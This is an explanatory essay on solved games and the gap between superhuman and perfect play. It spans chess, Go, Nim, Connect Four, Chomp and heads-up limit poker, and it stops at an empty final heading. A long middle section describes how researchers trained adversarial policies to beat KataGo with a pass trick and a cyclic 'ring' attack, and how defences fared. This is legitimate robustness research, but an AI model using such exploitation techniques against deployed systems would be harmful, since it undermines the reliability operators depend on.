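Chess has endgame databases, usually called tablebases, like those for checkers. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free set for all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* on the chess site Lichess. A commenter on the announcement put the total at 423,836,835,667,331 positions. Lichess' *Op1*, calculated with Marc Bourzutschky, adds a large selection of practical eight-piece positions and takes up 63 tebibytes. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, de Man, writing as syzygy, describes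 a program that could in principle compute the complete eight-piece set on ordinary hardware, but he does not expect anyone to finish the set before the end of 2030.

A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and no rule forces players to capture, so a search from the start would take much longer to reach these tables than in checkers. The checkers and Othello proofs allow a crude estimate of the work chess would need. The number of positions searched was about 4,500 times the square root of the total for checkers and about 15,000 times for Othello. If chess were similar and had 10⁴⁰ positions, a proof would have to search about 10²⁴ of them. At Edax's speed, that would take a million processor cores roughly 900 years. With 10⁵⁰ positions, it would take 100,000 times longer. Two games are weak evidence for a pattern, and chess is probably harder than this estimate suggests.

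Claims that chess is solved still turn up. In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Jouni matched two versions of the leading chess program against each other. All 100 games at the longer time limit were drawn, and he concluded, "It's over. Chess is solved." Another member replied that this does not strictly prove that chess is a draw, though he thought the accumulated evidence was becoming overwhelming. Chess may well be a draw, but a hundred games between two closely related programs cannot rule out a winning move that neither considers.

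*How to program a never-losing chess engine* (Romano, 2026) gives an algorithm that would find a strategy for never losing at chess, if one exists, but says it cannot be expected to find one quickly in practice. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof for chess or full-size Go.

For Go the gap is much wider. AlphaZero plays far better than any human on the full 19×19 board, which has 361 points, but the largest boards anyone has solved have 30. Kharma and Schintke solved 5×6, where Black wins by 4 points, and 3×10, where Black wins by 8. Their solver finishes 5×5 in about a minute and a half on a 192-thread machine. But the work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board, and they estimate that 6×6 would take around 50 days on the same machine. Even if the work grows tenfold only every three points, 9×9 would take about 10¹⁷ times as much work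 as 5×6, and 19×19 about 10¹¹⁰ times as much.

The solution to a game can also depend on its exact rules. Go needs a rule against endless repetition, and earlier solvers used a simplified one that was easier to compute with. Under that rule, Black captures everything on the 4×7 board and wins by 28 points. Kharma and Schintke used the stricter written Chinese rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Black's margin falls to 12 because White has a better reply to Black's 25th move in the published perfect game. That reply leads to a position where the rule forbids the recapture Black needs.

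## Does superhuman play mean perfect play?

Nobody can count the mistakes AlphaZero makes in chess or Go, because nobody knows what perfect play is in either game, but it certainly makes some. As Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) point out in *On the Road to Perfection?*, programs of this kind do not always get the same result when they play against themselves. Chess and Go involve no luck, so perfect play from the same starting position would always give the same result. If the results differ, the program made a mistake in at least one of the games.

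To measure how often programs make mistakes, researchers need a game small enough for a solver to check every move. Several teams have trained small versions of AlphaZero on such games. In each program, a neural network guides a tree search by suggesting moves and estimating who is winning. The program plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves the search preferred and who won. If training goes well, a better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

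### Chinese checkers on a tiny board

In *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games*, Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling (2021) turned Allis's three levels into measurements. For the ultra-weak level, they checked how often the agent's self-play games ended with the game-theoretic value. For the weak level, they played the agent's strategy against every possible reply and counted the lines that ended with the right result. For the strong level, they checked its judgement and its moves in every legal position.

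Ahmad and colleagues tested their agent on Chinese checkers on a 4×4 board with three pieces per player. This game has about 309,000 legal positions, and a solver proved that it is a win for the first player. The agent trained for 50 rounds of 800 games. From the twelfth round on, the first player won every game the agent played against itself, which the researchers count as ultra-weakly solving the game. That is generous, because we know only from the solver's proof that the agent had settled on the right result.

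On the weak measure, the agent won 98.0% of lines after 20 rounds, and further training did not improve the result. An untrained network with the same search already won 88.6%, so an average over every possible reply is a lenient test. A weak solution has no losing lines. If the agent always plays the same way, an opponent who knows one of the lines in the other 2% can use it to win every time.

The agent chose almost perfectly in positions its own strategy could lead to, and less well across all positions.

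### Nim

Nim is a better test of whether an agent has understood a game, because its perfect strategy is a short calculation. Players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player can take any number of counters, but only from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published the complete solution in 1901. It uses the *nim-sum*, which one finds by writing the heap sizes in binary and marking each column 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

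| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1001, or 9. Whenever the nim-sum is not zero, the player to move can win by making it zero on every turn. Here the only move that does this is removing the whole heap of 9. The opponent then has to change one heap, which makes at least one column odd again, and the first player can always restore zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

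Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent on this game in *Impartial Games* (2022, published in *Machine Learning* in 2026). They distinguish a *champion*, which gets the best possible result against any opponent from the starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in every legal position. These correspond to weak and strong solutions.

One of their examples shows how much a champion and an expert can differ. In a game with a heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1, the first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2, because every later move removes a single counter and the first player will take the last one. An agent that has memorised this one move is a champion. An expert must also know what to do in other positions, such as when the heap of 2 remains with 57 single counters. The right move is then to take just one counter from the heap of 2, because 57 is odd.

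The results got much worse as Zhou and Riis added heaps:

| Heaps | Positions | Visits per move in training | How often the network judged correctly who was winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1 to 9) | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 (1 to 11) | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 (1 to 13) | 645,120 | 100 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

They measured progress toward champion level with a rating based on games against the agent's earlier versions. The rating rose quickly with five heaps, rose slowly with six, and stalled with seven. Beating earlier versions is a much weaker achievement than being a champion as they define it, so even the five-heap rating doesn't show whether that agent was a champion.

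With five heaps, the network had learned the opening, putting 97.9% of its weight on removing the heap of 9, but it did badly in a position one move away. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to cut the 9 down to 2. The network put 97.4% on cutting it down to 1, which loses. It correctly rated the resulting position as terrible, yet the search gave the winning move only about nine of its more than four million visits. The whole game has 3,840 positions, which a simple program could have checked in an instant.

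More search did rescue a six-heap position, where the agent found the winning move somewhere between 1,024 and 65,536 visits. At the start of the seven-heap game, four million visits were not enough. (Zhou and Riis list taking 7 from the heap of 9 as a winning move there, but that loses. The right number is 3.)

### Why Nim is hard for a neural network

Zhou and Riis blame parity, whether a number is odd or even. Changing a single counter can reverse who is winning, and someone who can see all the heaps but one has no idea who is ahead. In chess, seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea. A network that learns from partial patterns therefore gets little useful information at first in Nim, so it guides the search badly, and the search then produces poor training examples for the network.

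Two control experiments support this explanation, though neither settles it. Zhou and Riis first replaced the five-heap network with lookup tables large enough to hold every position. The tables chose the right move about twice as often as the network did, so the network was a large part of the problem. But they reached only about 80% accuracy and were no better than the network at judging who was winning, so some of the shortfall came from the training itself. The second experiment used a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps. The best plan is to take one counter at a time, and the agent learned it within ten rounds. That version is easier in every way, so the result is weaker evidence about parity in particular.

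Riis has since proposed showing the network the previous position as well as the current one, a remedy that Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* demonstrates. Suppose a player has left heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent cuts the 7 to 5. This flips only the twos column, so the player can restore zero by flipping the twos column of another heap, cutting the 3 to 1, without looking at the other columns. This method is enough to hold on to a win, but it does not help in an unfamiliar position where nobody has been keeping the nim-sum at zero.

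### Connect Four and Chomp

In July 2026 Kong, Ram and Yu at Caltech ran the same kind of test on two other games in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. They compared agents with a perfect Connect Four solver by Pascal Pons and with their own solver for Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The player who has to take the top left square loses.

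They also trained a second version of each agent with hints, which pushed the network towards the moves the solver rated best. Each agent then played 60 games against itself:

| Game | Agent | Moves matching the solver | Games without a mistake | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With hints | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
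| Chomp 9×10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | With hints | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | With hints | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The Connect Four figures count a move as a mistake even if it only wins more slowly than necessary, because the solver prefers the fastest win and the slowest loss. Kong and colleagues list one of the standard agent's games move by move. The agent missed the solver's choice on 8 of 39 moves, and five of those mistakes changed the result under perfect play. The first was the opening move, in the sixth column instead of the centre, which turned a won game into a lost one. Both sides went on making mistakes, and the first player won, as it would have with perfect play. The game would therefore have counted as a success on the ultra-weak measure that Ahmad and colleagues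 used.

The Chomp agent did very well on square boards, where the first player has a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, leaving two equal arms, then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm, as in Nim with two equal heaps. In the listed games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the standard agent did this without a mistake. Rectangular boards have no such simple strategy, and the agent usually went wrong on its first move. Showing it the three latest positions, as Riis had suggested for Nim, did not help. Kong and colleagues think this is because a Chomp move can remove a whole block of squares, which makes the change much harder to read than in Nim.

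The hints made a big difference, but they require a solver, so nobody could use them to perfect a program for full-size chess or Go. The 10×11 agent also shows the gap between champion and expert. It made no mistakes in 60 games against itself, but missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions. Those games don't fully establish that it is a champion either, because they didn't test it against every possible reply.

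Kong and colleagues' abstract for the machine learning conference ICML describes the agents with hints as "reaching perfect play in Chomp and near-perfect play in Connect Four". Their fuller paper does not support this. Mistakes still occurred in 26 of 60 games on one of the two rectangular Chomp boards, and in every game of Connect Four.

### Would more training close the gap?

Kong and colleagues trained their Connect Four agents on only 14,000 games each, and others have done better with the same method. AlphaZero.jl's *Training a Connect Four Agent* describes one trained on at least 50,000 games with 600 visits per move. It made few mistakes that a player could have avoided by looking up to 14 moves ahead, but was still imperfect in openings and long-term decisions. The test counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result.

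Two other projects report better results from the starting position. In *AlphaZero*, a walkthrough for a university course, the Connect Four agent scored 50% against a perfect solver. A perfect player always wins when it moves first, so 50% is the highest possible score if each side moves first in half the games, and it means the agent won essentially every game in which it moved first. *Connect Four AlphaZero from Scratch* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, took three hours to build an agent that beat Pons's solver in seven of eight games when the agent moved first.

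To beat a perfect solver, the agent has to avoid every mistake that would change the result, so these agents were much closer to being champions than Kong's. But a losing solver delays the loss as long as it can and does not steer toward positions that the agent plays badly. If it always plays the same reply in a given position, eight games may cover very few different lines.

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained AlphaZero-style agents for Connect Four and 7×7 Hex with between 32 and 512 search visits per move. More visits made the agents' estimates of who was winning more accurate, but a much simpler agent, which looked only one move ahead in training, learned more accurate estimates than any of them. In Connect Four, the simpler agent trained in about two hours, compared with two days for the 512-visit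 agent, and played almost as well. When Boige and colleagues used its estimates in the AlphaZero-style agent's search, the number of mistakes fell at every amount of search. So even the 512-visit agent had room to improve, and not only through more search.

Part of the reason may be that AlphaZero learns who is winning by labeling every position in a game with the final result, so one late blunder gives earlier positions the wrong label. When Kong's standard Connect Four agent played against itself, the player in a lost position went on to win 117 times out of 814. The simpler agent learns from its own estimate of the position after the best next move, so a much later blunder does not directly affect the label.

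### What does this mean for chess and Go?

Nim is probably a poor guide to chess or Go. Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works, said the results do not diminish what self-play programs have achieved in those games. Parity does come up in chess, mainly in endings where whoever has to move loses. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a position that works like Nim with heaps of 3 and 2. The network ranked a losing pawn move first, but the search corrected it after a few visits. In another position, from a game against the chess program Stockfish, Leela failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves even after a million visits. A conventional alpha-beta search would usually find it almost at once.

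Single positions like these do not show how common such mistakes are. For that, Haque and colleagues compared Leela with endgame tablebases on every position with three or four pieces, kings included, in which a wrong move could change the result. With 400 visits per move, the strong version played every three-piece position correctly. Adding up their figures for the six kinds of four-piece ending, about 20.6 million positions, gives these mistake rates:

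| Version of Leela | Network alone | With 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1 in 10 | 1 in 120 |
| Strong | 1 in 430 | 1 in 29,000 |

Training and search both greatly reduced mistakes. In queen against rook and in pawn against pawn, increasing the search from 400 to 1,600 visits removed more than four-fifths of the remaining mistakes. Search occasionally made the choice of move worse for a while. In one position, the network alone picked the winning pawn move, but search switched to a king move that only draws and did not return to the pawn move until about 2,700 visits.

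This is good evidence that the gap between strong and perfect play shrinks with training and search, at least in a game that suits neural networks. It does not give a mistake rate for full chess, since four-piece endings are among the simplest positions in the game. The evidence for Go is even weaker. Boige and colleagues also tested their agents on 9×9 Go, but without a solver they could only play them against another program, which they note cannot show how far any agent is from perfect play.

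A low average mistake rate can also hide weak spots. Haque and colleagues found that in queen against rook endgames, Leela's network made more mistakes at distances from checkmate that were less common among the positions. An opponent can deliberately steer towards unusual positions, as the researchers who beat KataGo did.

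## Can a Go program that beats champions still lose to an amateur?

Go programs earned their reputation in ordinary matches, where nobody was trying to steer them into strange positions. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the five best players in the world, by four games to one. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. All eight games were played without a handicap. A program only as good as its opponents would win at least seven of the eight about one time in 28, so the results were good evidence that AlphaGo was better. ELF OpenGo, a later program built on the same principles, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, which an equal player would do about one time in a million.

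These results justified the claim that the best programs beat the best humans in normal games. Nobody had yet tested how such a program would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Outsiders could not run that test on AlphaGo, which DeepMind did not release, but they could run it on KataGo, which anyone can download.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, on games against KataGo rather than against itself. They kept KataGo frozen so that it could not learn from the games. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. When looking ahead, the adversary used that network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program predicts its opponent's moves as if they were its own.

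The adversary began as a random network that lost to almost every opponent, so the team first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever it won often enough.

The finished adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, using 600 visits per move to KataGo's 4,096. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. There was some reason to expect the attack to fail, because an idealised form of self-play provably converges to an equilibrium, and a program should meet the easy tricks during self-play and learn to avoid them.

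More search helped KataGo, but not enough. The adversary still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on a high-end home computer. (Each of those figures comes from only 50 games, so either could be off by ten points or more.)

Training the adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 14% of what KataGo's training had used.

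These results put a minimum on KataGo's exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and each program plays each colour equally often, perfect play would average zero. KataGo at 4,096 visits averaged about −0.95, so its exploitability was at least 0.95 out of a possible 1, almost as bad as always throwing scissors in rock-paper-scissors.

The adversary is a poor Go player, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, describes himself as a weak amateur, and he beat it. Other novices also beat it when the team put it on a public Go server for a month.

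### The argument about scoring

Many Go players did not accept the first adversary's wins as real. When two people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, which count every stone still on the board as alive and count an empty area for a player only if it borders only that player's stones.

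The adversary secured a small corner and left some hopeless stones in an area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without any search, passed as if the game were over, and the adversary passed too. KataGo then got no points for the empty area around the hopeless stones, and the adversary won with the points from its corner.

Human players would have scored those games as easy wins for KataGo, but the team used the rules KataGo trained under, so passing was a real mistake. The attack was more seriously limited by search. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% once KataGo used eight visits per move. It could get back to 88% by simulating KataGo's search in full, which takes much more computation. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* lists the passing trick among "uninteresting exploits".

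Wang and colleagues answered the criticism by changing KataGo so that it could not pass until passing made no difference to the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They repeated the training against the modified program and got the adversary described above, which does not use the passing trick. It won 97.3% of its games against the original KataGo and 95.7% against the modified one.

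### The ring

In Go, the empty points next to a connected group of stones are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. The adversary starts by making a small group inside KataGo's territory, with just enough space to survive. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then loosely surrounds the ring from outside and begins to fill its liberties.

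A fairly weak human player would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo plays elsewhere, and often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or two before it loses the whole ring and therefore the game. Wang and colleagues call this a *cyclic* attack.

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in a comment on the LessWrong post. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count a group's liberties, the network probably learned to pass running totals from stone to stone, adding new liberties along the way. This gives the correct count for a group shaped like a line or a tree, but on a ring a total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again. If a ring has six liberties and the network counts each of them twice, it will look as if the adversary needs twelve moves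 to capture the ring instead of six.

Training did little to teach the network a better method, because large rings in danger are rare. Wu estimated that they come up in fewer than one in a thousand games. In professional play, a notable case turns up only every few years.

Wu had some evidence for his account. When he edited the problem positions to break the ring without changing the rest of the fight, KataGo's misjudgement usually went away. Wang and colleagues also compared positions that differed by one stone, one with a complete ring and one without, and found that the network's internal activity differed sharply in a few places. Training KataGo on ring positions changed its activity in similar ways. Wu was more than 70% confident that the main points of his account were right. The post's author doubted that it fully explained the errors, because KataGo handles simpler problems involving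 surrounded groups. Wu replied that this fit his account, because those problems have no large ring.

### How people learned the trick

Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and used its method without a computer's help. On the Go server KGS, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone unconnected with the research. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

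So an amateur can beat a program that beats champions. But Pelrine is a very strong amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess, and the post's author told readers, "You personally probably can't."

Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250 or so, yet this adversary loses to novices. Other people have since used the ring to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. Around the same time as Wang's team, another group used a similar training method to win 65% of Go games against a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move.

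### Three attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where a ring attack was already under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for about 1,150 more processor-days, it won 47% of games against a patched KataGo using 4,096 visits.

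Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, took this further. The team, which included several of the people behind the original attack, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each:

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
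| The same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | Ring, attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two programs in the table had received over twice as much training on ring positions as the program Wang's team beat. Tseng and colleagues estimated that adapting the old ring attack took 8% of the computing that went into the defended program.

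The two-stone gift was a new kind of mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing as training the program it beat, but the attack worked less well than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

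For the second defence, the team trained KataGo and an adversary in turns. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving. Then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had already met, though rarely in every game, and remained vulnerable to the next one. To a human player, the rings in these attacks look much alike and are equally easy to deal with, but KataGo did not carry over what it had learned from one attack to the next.

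The ninth-round adversary, which used 26% as much computing as KataGo, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% as much, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported the 81% without the number of visits, which makes the defence look much weaker against that attack than it was.

The third defence tested Wu's idea that convolutional networks were to blame. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, which can relate distant points on the board directly. It lost 78% of games to a retrained ring adversary, and even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The convolutional design is therefore not the only cause. The other part of Wu's explanation, that self-play almost never produces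 these rings, still fits. But the transformer program was weaker than KataGo. The team estimated that it played at about the level of the best humans when it used 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A much larger transformer might still avoid the mistake.

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat, and protecting it against a particular attack took much less computing than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the attacker took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually be enough to protect KataGo against new ones, but that finding attacks would first have to take much less computing.

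AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that KataGo's newest networks are transformers and are significantly stronger for the same amount of search. The win rates above come from older networks, so they may not apply to the new ones. But the 2024 experiment is a reason not to assume that the new design has removed the flaw.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

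Gleave's "typically superhuman" and Wu's "superhuman on average" both fit these results. KataGo beats the best humans when they play normally, but it can lose to a much weaker player who knows where it goes wrong.

Some readers of the LessWrong post thought even this gave humans too much credit, because a computer had found the trick, using a large fraction of the computing that went into KataGo, and people had only copied it. The post's author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time, and that if someone beats Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, with an opening idea that a computer suggested, we say that the person beat Carlsen.

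The objector answered that it would be much less clear who had won if the preparation had involved millions of queries to a simulation of Carlsen. The author replied that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning moves, so a player has to learn a general idea and apply it to new positions, and that this is what it means to learn a game. The author also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit.

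The objection is right about what humans could do on their own. KataGo came out in 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before their research. Even so, KataGo can't be called superhuman without qualification, because Pelrine chose and played every move himself, under normal conditions, and won. Whether KataGo was stronger than the best humans depended on whether they knew about the ring, so a claim that it was superhuman should include that among the match conditions.

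### Shin Jin-seo's win in 2026

In July 2026, some of the press made the opposite mistake and gave a human too much credit. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He lost the first on 17 July, then won by 4.5 points on 19 July and by 11.5 points on 21 July.

Shin had a two-stone handicap, so he placed two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He had five hours per game, plus a 30-second allowance once they ran out, while KataGo ran on four graphics cards and had to move within 20 seconds, according to Lee Geon's *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (2026; roughly, "'Humans beat AI': Shin Jin-seo comes from behind to beat KataGo, with the first two straight wins in official two-stone games"). KataGo was also not allowed to calculate during Shin's turns, according to the Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*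 (2026).

Lee put the handicap in the headline. Others did not:

- Seoul Shinmun's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) announced after the second game that Shin was the first human to break through the "wall" of KataGo. The handicap appears in the summary.
- Edaily's *신진서, 최강 AI 카타고 꺾었다…1패 뒤 2연승 ‘인간의 역전승’* (2026) called the result a "human comeback victory". Its summary describes the match as the first official contest between a top human and an AI since Lee Sedol's in 2016, which overlooks Ke Jie's in 2017.
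- PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published in September, opens by saying that Shin "became the first human to defeat the AI platform KataGo" on 21 July.

PC Gamer's opening is wrong even apart from the handicap. Shin had already beaten KataGo on 19 July, and Pelrine had done it years earlier while giving KataGo nine stones. Lee makes a narrower claim, that Shin was the first professional to win two official two-stone games in a row against KataGo since Go programs became much stronger.

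Two stones are a large advantage at this level. The Yangcheng Evening News valued them at about 17 points. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported that Shin began the last game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. By either figure, KataGo reduced his lead in both of the games he won, by 12 to 14 points in the second game and 5 to 7 in the third. That is only a rough measure of who played better, because a player who is ahead can give up points for safety, and KataGo plays mainly to win, not to lose by less.

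The 20-second limit probably mattered much less. If ten million visits take over an hour on a high-end home computer, that computer would complete at most about 55,000 in 20 seconds. The match machine may have been faster or slower, and newer networks may take longer per visit. But the total would have to be hundreds of times smaller to fall to 64 visits, the level at which Tseng and colleagues estimated the December 2023 version became superhuman.

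Shin won without a trick like the ring. In the second game he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that used up a lot of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he avoided fights and built territory, and his estimated chance of winning never dropped below 99%. One would expect a strong player to protect a lead this way, and it worked against a program that had beaten Shin badly four days before.

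The match therefore suggests that the best human is within about two stones of KataGo under these conditions. Three games are weak evidence for anything more exact, since a player with a 30% chance in each would still win at least two about one time in five. The match also does not show that Shin could win a series on even terms, though "first human to win series" suggests this to readers who don't know about the handicap. Shin did not claim that he could, and in Edaily's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), he said he would like to try from a less favourable position next time.

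## Have poker and Stratego been mastered?

Wang's team had to train an adversary to find out how badly KataGo could lose. For one form of poker, heads-up limit Texas hold'em, researchers have calculated a program's worst case directly. In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with up to five shared cards. The dealer turns the shared cards face up in stages, and the players bet after each stage. *Heads-up* means only two people play, and *limit* means the rules fix the size of the bets and the number of raises.

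Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta, where Schaeffer's team had solved checkers, built a program called Cepheus to play heads-up limit hold'em. In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that the game was "essentially weakly solved". They used "weakly" in Allis's sense and added "essentially" because Cepheus's strategy is extremely close to an equilibrium but not exactly one.

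### How Cepheus learned to play

Heads-up limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible states, fewer than checkers, but the checkers methods do not work on it. A solver cannot settle the last round of betting first and work backwards, because the right play there depends on what happened earlier and why. Whether to call a bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs, and how often to bluff depends on how often the other player calls. A solver also can't skip as much of the game as the checkers team did, because players don't choose the cards. Bowling explained in a 2015 feature carried by MacSurfer that a solver must account for every card that might turn up.

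Cepheus learned through a form of self-play based on *regret*, the difference between what an option would have earned and what the player earned. Suppose a player throws rock, loses to paper and scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1, so the regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The method adds up regrets over many rounds and picks each option in proportion to its total, so in the next round the player throws scissors with probability two-thirds and paper with probability one-third. When two copies of a program play each other this way, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

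In poker, the program keeps separate totals for every situation a player can tell apart from their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. It also weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's play were to lead there. Researchers call this counterfactual regret minimisation. Cepheus used a faster version in which a total never falls below zero. If raising has a total of −500 and then starts gaining 10 a round, the older method does not try it for another fifty rounds, while the newer one tries it at once.

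Cepheus had to compute a strategy for 14 trillion decision points, even after merging hands that differ only in their suits. That is about a thousand times as many as in any hidden-information game solved before. The computation took 1,579 rounds over 68.5 days on 200 computers, and the results filled about 11 terabytes.

### The test of a lifetime of play

The team then computed the best possible reply to Cepheus, which gives its exploitability exactly. Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a *big blind*, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Cepheus's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

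Bowling and colleagues proposed calling a game essentially solved if someone playing against a strategy for a lifetime could not tell it from an exact solution with 95% confidence. They took a lifetime to be 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the total over a lifetime has a standard deviation of about 39,000. A player would have to win about 64,000 big blinds for the result to be distinguishable from luck with 95% confidence. The best possible opponent against Cepheus would expect to win about 60,000, so Cepheus narrowly meets the standard.

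The test is generous because the opponent would be behind after 70 years only about one time in sixteen. On the same assumptions, nine more years of play would be enough to detect the difference. The test is also very strict, since the opponent has to know Cepheus's whole strategy and never make a mistake, which no human could do. A lifetime is an arbitrary length of play, but the exploitability figure used in the test applies to every possible opponent.

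The calculation also proved that the dealer has the advantage, as players had long believed. With perfect play, the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

### How "heads-up limit" disappeared

The paper's title had already left out the qualifiers "essentially" and "weakly". The University of Alberta (2015) then announced that Cepheus was the first program to play "an essentially perfect game of poker", but that statement didn't specify which form of poker. The feature on MacSurfer says "Poker has been solved" and names the game two sentences later. The TechGraphs headline, *Researchers Create Computer Program You’ll Never Beat At Poker*, omits "heads-up limit", which appears only in the article.

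The Christian Science Monitor's *How a computer program took the gambling out of poker* named the game correctly but told readers that they would be "guaranteed to lose" if they spent an evening playing Cepheus. Figures that Bowling's team published later contradict this. The best fifth of regular visitors to the team's website lost about 0.087 big blinds per hand. Over an evening of 500 hands, such a player would expect to lose about 44 big blinds, but the standard deviation of the result is about 112, so the player would finish ahead roughly one evening in three. EE Journal (2015) kept "two-player limit" in its report and quoted Bowling saying that he did not claim Cepheus would win money on every hand.

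Inside Science was also careful to report that no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, had not been solved, and that Bowling thought it probably never would be. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) mistakenly attributed the 2015 result to a game with 10¹⁶⁴ possible states. That is roughly the size of no-limit hold'em, and about 10¹⁴⁶ times the size of the game Cepheus plays.

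### What strong no-limit programs were hiding

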